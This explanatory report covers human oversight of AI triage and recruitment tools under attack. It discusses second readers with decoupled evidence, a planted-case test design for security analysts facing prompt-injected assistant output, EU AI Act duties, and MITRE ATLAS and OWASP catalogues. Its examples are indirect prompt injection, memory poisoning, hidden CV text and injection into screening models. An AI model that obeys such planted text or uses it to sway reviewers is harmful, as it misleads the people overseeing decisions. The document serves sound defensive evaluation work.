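A second reader helps most when the two readers make unrelated mistakes. If each independently misses 40% of attacks, only 16% get past both. If they read the same tampered summary, they may both miss the same 40%, in which case the second reader doubles the work without catching any more attacks.

Dykstra lists decoupled evidence as a principle for designing accountable systems. In a security operations center, this could mean giving the second analyst the raw logs, or records from a different monitoring tool, without the first analyst's verdict. A second AI agent needs separate evidence too, and the agents in AIDA didn't have it.

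### Testing operators and AI together

To find out how often attacks change decisions, an organisation can put realistic cases into the normal workflow and record what operators decide.

A security operations center could simulate an intrusion that its analysts should escalate, then prepare one version of the assistant's output from the unaltered records and another from records with planted text. Analysts would get one version at random among their ordinary alerts, with their usual time limits and tools. The main result would be the difference in escalation rates between the two versions. If analysts escalated 85% of cases with clean output and 50% with manipulated output, the attack would have lowered the escalation rate by 35 percentage points. The 15% of cases missed with clean output would be due to ordinary problems of workload or skill.

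Tests should also take timing into account. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* counts an attack on a defence that raises alarms as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. Similarly, an analyst who escalates an intrusion after the data has been taken hasn't prevented the theft.

Planted cases have to be rare, or analysts will start looking for them, as the radiologists did in the test with altered mammograms. But rare cases make a test slow. Detecting a rise in missed attacks from 20% to 40% would usually take about 80 decisions with each version. If ten analysts each got one planted case a week, the test would take somewhat longer than 16 weeks, because repeated decisions by the same person aren't fully independent. Someone outside the shift also has to know which cases are planted, so that nobody shuts down a real server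 in response.

The same test can compare countermeasures. It has to include harmless cases and record the time analysts spend, because a warning that made them escalate everything would look perfect if every case were an attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want test reports to include what the attacker could influence, what behaviour resulted, how often and under what conditions it happened, which objective failed, the consequences and a recommended fix. Few studies in this field report all of that for a human decision.

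### Legal duties and security catalogues

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers those who sell, deploy or use such a system, so it might apply to a supplier that builds a deceptive recommender. An applicant who hides text in a CV probably falls outside it, because the AI system belongs to the employer.

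Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Recruitment tools are on the high-risk list, but a security operations centre's triage assistant probably isn't. The Act also requires a second reader for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, two people who compare the same pair of images may make the same mistake.

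The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Security catalogues help organisations decide what to test. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and its list for AI agents includes exploiting people's trust in the agents. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's warning that attackers can also inject instructions into a model that screens for injections. Neither MITRE ATLAS nor the OWASP lists define an acceptable failure rate.

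### Can human oversight do what the law expects?

Article 14 treats human oversight as a way to prevent or reduce harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Supporters of this approach can cite several successes. Some radiologists spotted most of the altered images, forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and people who saw descriptive flags kept their unbiased judgement. A human overseer can also phone a colleague or notice that a story makes no sense, and people affected by a decision have someone they can challenge.

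Critics reply that the law was written for reviewers with enough time and evidence, but many operators have neither. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls too heavily on providers, since the workplace and task design also cause the bias. For example, an employer may give reviewers only 20 seconds per case, even if the system it bought has excellent override controls.

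Dykstra considers the obvious objection to this criticism, that managers have always signed off work they didn't fully understand, so AI output should be treated no differently. Dykstra replies that a colleague bears responsibility for a recommendation, works at a pace reviewers can match and often admits uncertainty. A colleague is also harder for outsiders to influence than an AI agent that reads their text. I think Dykstra is right about speed and outside influence, but the point about uncertainty is weaker because people can also be confidently wrong.

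Much of the disagreement is about what counts as oversight. Reviewers who get independent evidence and have time to use it can stop some attacks, and an organisation can measure how many. If reviewers only approve summaries, they may add almost no protection, though the two arrangements could look similar in a compliance document. A regulator could tell them apart by asking for the results of tests with planted cases, including how often reviewers rejected manipulated outputs under their normal workload.
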